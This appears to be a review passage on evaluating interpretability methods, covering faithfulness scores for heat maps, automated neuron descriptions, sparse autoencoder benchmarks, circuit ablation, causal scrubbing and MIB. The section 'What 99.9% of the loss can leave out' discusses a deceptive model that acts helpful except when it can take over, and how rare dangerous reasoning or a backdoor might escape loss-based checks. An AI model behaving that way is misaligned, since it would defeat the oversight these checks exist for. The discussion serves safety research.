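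In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) score explanations without removing anything. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to each feature and check how well the total reproduces the model's outputs on new data. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average output scores 0. On 13 real datasets, SHAP averaged 0.80 and partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with one feature, averaged 0.70. On five artificial datasets with independent features, partial dependence plots were slightly ahead, as their theory predicts. Even a single score with a clear justification can therefore rank methods differently on different data.

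The researchers' score correlated moderately with the faithfulness correlation score, at 0.45, when both ranked the same four methods on the same model and data. The researchers also deliberately damaged explanations to test which scores would detect the damage. Shuffling the values in SHAP's explanations lowered their score from 0.80 to −0.42, but the infidelity score failed on shuffled explanations. No reasonable interpretation of faithfulness would favour a shuffled explanation, so this failure is hard to attribute to an incomplete definition of faithfulness.

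### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Removing parts of an input produces something the model never saw in training, such as a photograph full of black dots. If the output falls, the missing pixels may have been important, or the picture may have become too strange for the model to recognise.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, used pixel flipping to compare Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, with random importance values on a standard image classifier. The random values scored better, because masking random pixels lowered the classifier's accuracy faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM rated highest. A likely reason is that random masking damages the whole picture, whereas Grad-CAM's top pixels are close together, so masking them leaves the rest intact.

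In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, a researcher computes heat maps for all the training images, replaces the most important pixels in each, and trains a new network on the altered images, using the same design and starting point as the original. The altered images are then no longer unlike the ones the network was trained on. If the new network's accuracy is much lower than the original's, the replaced pixels contained information important for the task.

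Retraining takes a lot of computation, since the researcher needs a new network for each method and each number of removed pixels. The resulting score applies only to a method as a whole, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to trust one heat map. A deeper problem is that the new network is not the one that needed explaining. Suppose a model relies entirely on word A, although word B always appears with it and would work equally well. An explanation that names A is correct. But if a researcher deletes A from every text and retrains, the new model can learn to use B and remain just as accurate, so the correct explanation scores poorly. ROAR measures whether other information in the data can replace what was removed, which is different from whether a particular model used the removed information.

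ROAD is designed to avoid retraining by filling in removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. In LATEC, its rankings correlated negatively with those of the pixel-removal scores it was meant to improve on. This could mean that unnatural inputs had badly distorted the older scores, or that ROAD itself has problems. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* found that ROAD was no more consistent than simple alternatives across a wider range of models and datasets.

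### Averaging the scores

A weighted average of faithfulness scores always produces a ranking, but the weights can determine which method wins. Suppose method A scores 0.8 on one test and 0.3 on another, while method B scores 0.5 and 0.7, and higher is better on both. If the tests are weighted equally, B wins with 0.60 to A's 0.55. If the first test gets 70% of the weight, A wins with 0.65 to B's 0.56.

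| Weights | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The methods tie when the first test's weight is 4/7, or about 0.57. A report that gave only the averages would not show that a small change in the weights reverses the result.

Equal weights also favor some approaches over others. Three of LATEC's 11 faithfulness scores add or remove pixels in small batches and tend to agree, so a simple average would count this approach three times. Klein and colleagues add that scores often have different scales and that a few extreme values can dominate an average. They recommend using many different scores, converting each to a ranking, and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. Reporting the variation is essential because an average can hide disagreement. LRP attention has an average faithfulness rank of about 7.5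 on photographs, which looks slightly better than average, but it ranks first on three scores and last on one.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could separate incomplete requirements from measurement error by training models with planted rules, such as "A or B, plus C". They would know which words are enough for a prediction and which words the prediction depends on. They would also have to specify each explanation's claim and test that same claim with several scores, varying the replacement values and the number of words removed.

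Shanklin and colleagues would be right about the main cause of the disagreement if scores for the same claim agreed and ranked true explanations above false ones, while scores for different claims still conflicted. Researchers could then agree on one score for each kind of claim. If scores for the same claim still disagreed, researchers would first need to improve the measurements. A general-purpose score would have to pass a harder test, because it would need to identify the true explanations whatever they claimed, on models not used to develop it.

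Planted rules are hard to make realistic. Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images by known rules so that they would know which pixels mattered, but this worked only with very simple models. The results did not resemble what they later found with a more complex classifier and real photographs.

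## Whether scores for neuron and feature descriptions detect false ones

Descriptions in words are easier to test than heat maps in one respect, because they predict something researchers can observe directly. A neuron described as responding to dogs should be active when a dog appears and inactive otherwise. Researchers can check this without deciding how to replace a missing pixel, but they still have to choose which inputs to check.

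### How automated scoring works

The GPT-2 model that Bills and colleagues studied has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to describe by hand, so they used GPT-4. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain the method in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-2 processed 50,000 text excerpts, and GPT-4 described each neuron from the 20 that activated it most strongly. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator, predicting the neuron's activations from the description alone. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

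Suppose the description is "dogs" and the text is "The old dog kept barking". The real activations on the five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, because the simulator correctly predicted a strong activation on "dog" and missed only the weak one on "barking".

Most descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but Bills and colleagues considered most of those neurons uninteresting. A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, or that the simulator is weak. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a high score might reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns instead of the quality of the description.

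Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter score, which measures how much GPT-2's output changes when the simulator's predictions replace the neuron's activations. The score is 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions preserve it no better than the neuron's average activation does. This takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

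Later scores use simpler yes-or-no judgments. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes two of them. In detection, a language model reads a description and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with the language model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

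Detection scores are still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model in which only a few neurons are active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of these neurons, then used each description to classify 20 new texts, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 57% for neurons in a small conventional model and 50% for guessing.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

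Suppose researchers test a neuron on 1,000 images. It is active on the 100 images of dogs and inactive on the rest. Animals appear in 300 images, including the 100 of dogs, and poodles appear in 20. The description "animals" is therefore too broad, and "poodles" is too narrow.

Recall is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the description. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. The table also gives accuracy on all 1,000 images and on a sample in which half the images activate the neuron, as in *Sparse Transformer*.

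| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, half-and-half sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animals | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Poodles | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Unicorns (in no images) | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A researcher would accept "animals" after checking only recall, or "poodles" after checking only precision. Accuracy on all the images is no better, because the neuron is usually inactive and so "unicorns" scores higher than "animals".

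The half-and-half sample solves that problem but can give overly broad descriptions high scores, especially for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one text in 10,000, and its description fits ten times as many texts, including all the active ones. The description's precision is only 0.1. But it fits fewer than one in 1,000 of the texts where the feature is inactive, so its expected accuracy on the sample is above 0.999.

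Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found that many of GPT-4's highest-scoring descriptions of neurons were inaccurate. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They measured precision by having GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each description, and recall by searching a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron.

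The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions' accuracy in these tests had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's original scores. This suggests that differences among the top scores mean little. It does not show that the scores are useless for telling good descriptions from terrible ones, because every description in the sample had scored at least 0.8.

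Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the choice of texts. Each original score used ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random excerpts will contain it. The wrong description could therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

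### Sanity checks for the metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for this kind of mistake. They first showed that the methods of 19 earlier studies, which look very different, all compare a neuron's activation on each input with whether the description fits that input. Even the common practice of showing people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether a description fits them can be written this way, though it measures only recall.

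The researchers then corrupted the second list in two ways. In the missing labels test, they removed half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A good metric should fall in both tests. For the dog neuron, IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5 in each test, but precision would stay at 1 with missing labels and recall would stay at 1 with extra labels.

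The table gives the share of real neurons for which each metric fell noticeably, averaged over several vision and language settings. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's last layer. It measures how consistently the metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.

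| Metric | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
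| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

Only the last five passed. Passing required more than 90% in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that matched a concept perfectly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC summarises the two across thresholds. Other popular metrics failed, including AUC, which measures how often a positive example ranks above a negative one, and the difference in average activation between inputs that fit a description and inputs that don't.

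The metrics failed mainly because the neurons were rarely active. If a neuron is active on 10 inputs in 100,000, removing half of the correct labels lowers accuracy by only 0.00005. For neurons that were active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test.

These results show weaknesses in two common scores. Correlation passes when the inputs are a representative sample but fails with the mixture of top-activating and random excerpts that Bills and colleagues used. Detection on equal numbers of active and silent inputs amounts to balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups. Balanced accuracy often missed descriptions that were too broad.

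A metric can fail a check and still be useful. Precision and balanced accuracy did almost as well as F1 on the neurons with known concepts, perhaps because many of the wrong descriptions there were not close to correct. Oikarinen and colleagues regard their checks as necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that cosine similarity, which passed, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

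All these metrics test what activates a neuron, not what effect its activation has. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It could be causing later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences. In both cases, "full stops" would accurately describe what activates it.

Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons by swapping their activations between inputs. If a neuron represents years, giving it the activation it had on an input with a different year while the model completes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer. They found little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. This may partly be because models spread information over many neurons, so changing one has little effect even if its description is right.

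### Tests on randomised networks

An accurate description may also reveal nothing about what a network has learned. One way to check is to compare a trained network with a randomised one, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they tested whether heat maps changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes their second test, which compares a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The heat maps should differ in both tests.

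The results of these tests depend on the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test with random weights, passes a version in which each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label. This is probably because any method has only one thing to outline when a picture contains a single object. A method can therefore fail because the dataset is too easy as well as because the method is bad.

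In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and randomised the weights in three ways. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each version, had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

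In many settings, the scores for trained and randomised models were similar. Scores were near chance only in a control where the same word produced different random noise each time it appeared. The gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blamed the scoring more than the autoencoders. One noted that autoencoders trained on random models still learn features for single tokens, and that these are the easiest to describe. Examples from Heap and colleagues support this, as one feature of an untrained model responded to "papers" and another to "trainers". A random network gives the same word nearly the same activations whenever it appears, so an autoencoder can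 learn a feature for that word.

Heap and colleagues also found that they could distinguish trained models from randomised ones by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation, or how widely it was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four has 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Some features in the trained models had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. The researchers argue that a high average score is not evidence that an autoencoder has learned something from a trained model, but they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

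The description "papers" is true of the feature in the random network, so its high score was correct. However, the score is not evidence of learned computation.

### SAEBench

Researchers use scores for whole autoencoders to decide which designs to develop, which raises a related problem. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures.

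| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the language model still predicts text well when it uses the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether descriptions predict when features are active |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether a general feature has gaps that more specific features fill |
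| RAVEL | Whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but not other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one class leaves other classes unaffected |

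Earlier researchers had mostly tried to improve reconstruction for a given number of active features. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features together, were slightly worse than some rivals by that standard. But at the usual numbers of active features, they did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the last two in the table. The oldest design, ReLU, was worst at reconstruction but had the best result of all on sparse probing when more than 200 features were active.

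Larger autoencoders generally had better reconstruction and description scores, but most designs got worse at keeping concepts separate as they grew. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that gains on the usual proxies do not reliably carry over to practical performance. They do not combine the eight measures into one score, because any weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. Simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks, as they did in AxBench.

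Chanin, who helped create SAEBench, audited six of its measures, including a newer version of sparse probing, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He found that scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation could get worse as an autoencoder trained, which would imply that training was harmful, and he advises against using either measure. Matryoshka's lead on those two is therefore weak evidence, but its lead on the other three still supports the conclusion that reconstruction alone is a poor guide.

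Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each. On several measures, a different variant scored best in each round of training. The measures' rankings of these variants were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four autoencoders that differed more. The most reliable measure was the newer sparse probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but even that test separated similar variants poorly.

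In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose features were partly random. The underlying language model was trained normally.

| Measure | Trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
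| Editing facts (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the version that matched most closely, each feature started in a random direction but could still learn by turning up to about 37 degrees during training. When the directions were fixed, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, but the sparse probing score barely fell. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

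Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not of autoencoders themselves.

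### What a description score would have to pass

A trustworthy score should fall when someone makes a correct description broader or narrower, even if the feature is rare. Correlation, F1, IoU and AUPRC can meet this requirement when computed on a fair sample of inputs, but collecting one can take a lot of work. If a feature is active on one text in 100,000, finding 50 active examples takes about five million texts. Huang and colleagues avoided most of this work by collecting two sets of texts, one that fits the description and one that activates the neuron.

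The score should also be higher for true descriptions than for false ones when a feature's meaning is known, including for features deep inside a network. Chanin could not run this test on automated interpretability because his artificial features had no meaning in words. But Atkinson and Feucht report that researchers have built artificial neurons with known meanings to test tools that write descriptions. Researchers could use the same neurons to test scores, especially with false descriptions that are close to the true ones.

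Anyone who uses a score as evidence of learning should also report the score for a randomised network. A comparison with single-token descriptions would help too. Bills and colleagues did something similar when they compared GPT-4's descriptions with a table of each neuron's average activation for every token.

Differences between scores also have to be larger than the noise. Chanin estimates that, for one widely used autoencoder, the scores from two single runs of automated interpretability must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The trained autoencoders scored 0.03 higher than the partly random ones, so by that standard the difference is probably real but small, although the threshold could be different in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment.

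A score that met these conditions would be enough for someone who only wants to find texts about dogs, but changing how a model treats dogs would also require evidence that changing the feature has the expected effect.

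## Whether circuit scores identify the true mechanism

A description can accurately predict when a neuron is active even if the neuron has no effect on the output. Researchers who propose a circuit make the stronger claim that particular components and connections produce a behaviour. They test this by changing the network and measuring the effect.

### How researchers score a circuit

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 that has since been widely studied. It completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Anna". To score such a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They usually measure the behaviour by m, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one.

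Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use a normalised formula:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m(nothing) is the result when researchers ablate every component. A score of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every component ablated. The table shows an invented example in which the score depends on the kind of ablation.

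| | One kind of ablation | Another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Everything ablated | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Circuit alone | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Score | 2.8/3.5 = 0.8 | 0.8/2.0 = 0.4 |

Zero ablation sets activations to 0, mean ablation replaces them with their average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces them with activations from a different input. The last two preserve whatever is the same across the inputs. If the next word in every input should be a name, mean ablation preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes it, so the circuit also has to include whatever determines that a name comes next.

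### How much the ablation changes published results

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored several published circuits.

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. They did not subtract a baseline, and they applied mean ablation to whole components. Their hypothesis was about connections, but when Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%. A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out parts of the network that work against the right answer. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating components at every word, rather than only at the words the hypothesis specified, also lowered the scores.

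The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual sentences.

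The baseline score can also depend on the ablation method. In one task, a model has to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. With everything ablated, it is right about 33% of the time under mean ablation, the same as guessing. Under resample ablation it is never right, because the replacement activations always come from an athlete who plays a different sport.

Even when the true algorithm is known, the circuit counted as correct can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined tiny networks that a program had compiled from known instructions. One network calculates what share of the letters so far are x's, and one of its connections carries only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resample ablation, which preserves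 the information. Earlier researchers had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when they tested three automatic search methods based on resample ablation. All three methods scored imperfectly against that circuit but perfectly against the resample-ablation circuit.

This resembles the disagreement between attribution scores, where a general requirement of faithfulness left important choices open. Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, Miller and colleagues advise testing a hypothesis about connections by ablating connections. But the choice between zero and mean ablation depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain.

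### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests which parts of a network matter, but not what they compute. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a stricter test. The researcher has to state what each part represents, and the test makes every replacement that should be harmless if that statement is true.

Suppose a network reads three numbers and answers "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C is irrelevant. If so, A's activation should be interchangeable between an input that starts with 5 and one that starts with 8, and C's should be interchangeable between any two inputs. Causal scrubbing makes all such replacements at once, using randomly chosen inputs, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

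Suppose the researcher wrongly thinks that A checks whether the first number is odd. The test can then replace A's activation for 5 with its activation for 1, and the network will wrongly answer "no" to (5, 0, 7). An ordinary circuit score would miss this mistake, because A belongs to the circuit either way. Causal scrubbing can detect it because it intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023).

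Redwood Research tried the test on a small network that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On its scale, 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. The researchers believed that the network made two checks:

- whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds
- whether any closing parenthesis comes too early

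The network kept 88% of its performance when the hypothesis specified how it carried out the first check, 84% when it specified how it carried out the second, and 72% when it specified both. More detailed hypotheses allow more replacements, so they tend to score lower. A vague hypothesis can therefore outscore a detailed one that is mostly right, and the score is hard to interpret without knowing how much the hypothesis specifies.

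The test also helped improve a hypothesis. Language models often repeat earlier sequences, so they are likely to follow "Ada" with "Lovelace" if "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this preserved only 35% of the model's performance. After the researchers revised the account to let information flow through more routes, the figure rose to 86%.

Passing causal scrubbing does not guarantee that a hypothesis is true, unlike a valid proof of the kind Gross and colleagues used to establish a network's accuracy. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which one a component represents. Errors can also cancel out. If a hypothesis omits one component that contributes 10% of the performance and another that reduces performance by the same amount, it could still score 100%. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add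 details to the hypothesis to expose omissions like these.

Few explanations of realistic models do well on this test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits in language models whose weights are mostly zero, which should make them easier to understand. The circuits did not fully satisfy causal scrubbing, so the researchers used mean ablation, a much easier test. Yet *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests. The strictest, full causal abstraction, requires a closer match between the network and the explanation.

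Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, later wrote that its main contribution was "a single number for the whole explanation", and that getting one required making all the replacements at once. He still considered it the most reasonable measure of how much someone has explained. But his team stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores, and he now recommends judging methods by their performance on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic had held up well. The scores could be low because the test is too demanding or because the explanations are poor, and Shlegeris believes the explanations are poor.

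### What 99.9% of the loss can leave out

In an online discussion, Vojta Kovařík objected to using the share of loss explained as a guarantee of safety. He imagined a superintelligent system that acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to take over the world. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" could account for all the measured loss, because the tests never include such a chance.

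Rare behaviours cause the same problem here as in surprise accounting. If a model behaves dangerously on one input in 10,000 and every input contributes equally to the loss, an explanation that omits the dangerous behaviour could still account for 99.99% of the loss. Researchers could give the important inputs more weight, but Kovařík argued that they cannot know which inputs those are.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the number can still track progress. For most tasks, nobody can write down an understandable procedure that performs as well as a language model, so explaining a high share of the loss in terms people could follow would be impressive. But for tasks such as sorting, people already know procedures that work. A researcher could describe one of these and match the model's performance without learning how the model does the task, so Greenblatt recommended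 causal scrubbing for those cases. Kovařík agreed that the metric is good for tracking intellectual progress and narrowed his claim, saying that even 100% would not mean that someone understood the system.

Greenblatt thought that explaining 99.9% of the loss, with a check such as causal scrubbing, would probably mean understanding almost everything interesting that the model had learned in training. The missing 0.1% could still be fatal, as could a backdoor that someone had inserted by other means. But he expected a deceptive model to reason about its deception on a fairly large share of inputs, so a good explanation would have to include that reasoning. A high score is therefore much more reassuring if dangerous reasoning is frequent than if it happens only when an opportunity arises, and we cannot tell from the score which is the case.

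### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods using the same tasks, the same metrics and the same altered inputs that supply replacement activations. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small network trained to contain a known circuit. The main tasks are choosing the right name, two-digit arithmetic, simple questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

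One track compares methods for finding circuits. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size. This avoids rewarding a method for a lucky choice of size. Two metrics summarize the curve: CPR is the area under it, and CMD is the area between it and 1. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.3 because it omits parts that hinder the right answer, CPR improves but CMD worsens, because the circuit no longer behaves like the full model. CPR suits researchers who want the parts that help with a task, and CMD suits those who want the whole mechanism.

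Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7, where 0 is perfect. The best method overall had CMDs from 0.00 to 0.22. It estimates each connection's effect from gradients at several points between the original input and the altered one.

The network with the known circuit allows a more direct test. In the table, recovery measures how well a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

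| Method | CMD for GPT-2 on the name task (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, resample ablation | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Gradients averaged along a path of activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Replacing each connection in turn had the best CMD for GPT-2 but was worse than random at recovering the known circuit. Mean ablation did much worse than resample ablation by CMD but slightly better at recovery. The columns are for different networks, and the researchers used fewer examples for the slowest method, so this is weak evidence about any one method. But it suggests that a good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections.

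The other track is about where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the 1 carried when adding 38 and 25. A researcher picks features that might store it and, during that addition, replaces their values with those from 41 + 12, which has no carry. If those features store the carry, the model should answer 53 instead of 63. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer.

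Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the activations by training on the expected answers. The other methods start with existing units, such as neurons or SAE features, and learn only which of them to swap. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over layers.

| Intermediate result | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (Gemma-2, colour questions) | 77% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
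| Continent of a city (Gemma-2) | 75% | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| The carried 1 (Llama-3.1) | 54% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

DAS did best overall, as expected, because it is the only method that adjusts its features to fit the hypothesis. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were no better than plain neurons, which is consistent with AxBench's finding that SAEs did worse than simple methods at steering.

The low scores for the carried 1 have two possible explanations. The models may not carry at all, much as Anthropic found that Claude adds by parallel paths, or they may store the 1 in a form that these methods cannot find. A low score therefore shows that at least one of the hypothesis and the search method is wrong, but not which.

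Other researchers have since improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both helped to find circuits. For intermediate results, methods that can learn nonlinear features did substantially better. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work showing that methods for matching an algorithm to a network can succeed on networks with random weights. A more flexible method might score higher because it can fit more hypotheses, so its results need to be compared with those on a randomised network.

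### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score may not identify a unique mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this problem non-identifiability. They studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true. There are several ways to do this with logic gates:

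- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as logic gates that were consistent with its activations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

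The network has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits share many of them, but some of the explanations describe different algorithms. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one interpretation.

These networks are far simpler than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could be smaller in realistic models. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest circuit did not solve the problem, and they question whether one extra node justifies rejecting a completely different explanation.

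Redundancy is one reason different circuits can get the same score. Suppose either of two components, P and Q, can produce the right answer alone. A circuit with only P and a circuit with only Q would both score 1. Ablating P and Q separately and then together can reveal the redundancy.

| Ablated | What happens | "P does it" predicts | "Q does it" predicts | "Either can do it" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
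| P | Still works | Fails | Still works | Still works |
| Q | Still works | Still works | Fails | Still works |
| P and Q | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the last explanation gets all three predictions right. More interventions can therefore show which explanation is right in some cases, but a network with thousands of components has far too many combinations of them to test.

Published circuits have shown related weaknesses in tests. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether six circuits preserved the model's behaviour, contained most of what produced it, and had no unnecessary parts. Circuits built into models by hand met these criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. They also found that, for two circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference. *Understanding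 AI from the Inside* (2026) estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

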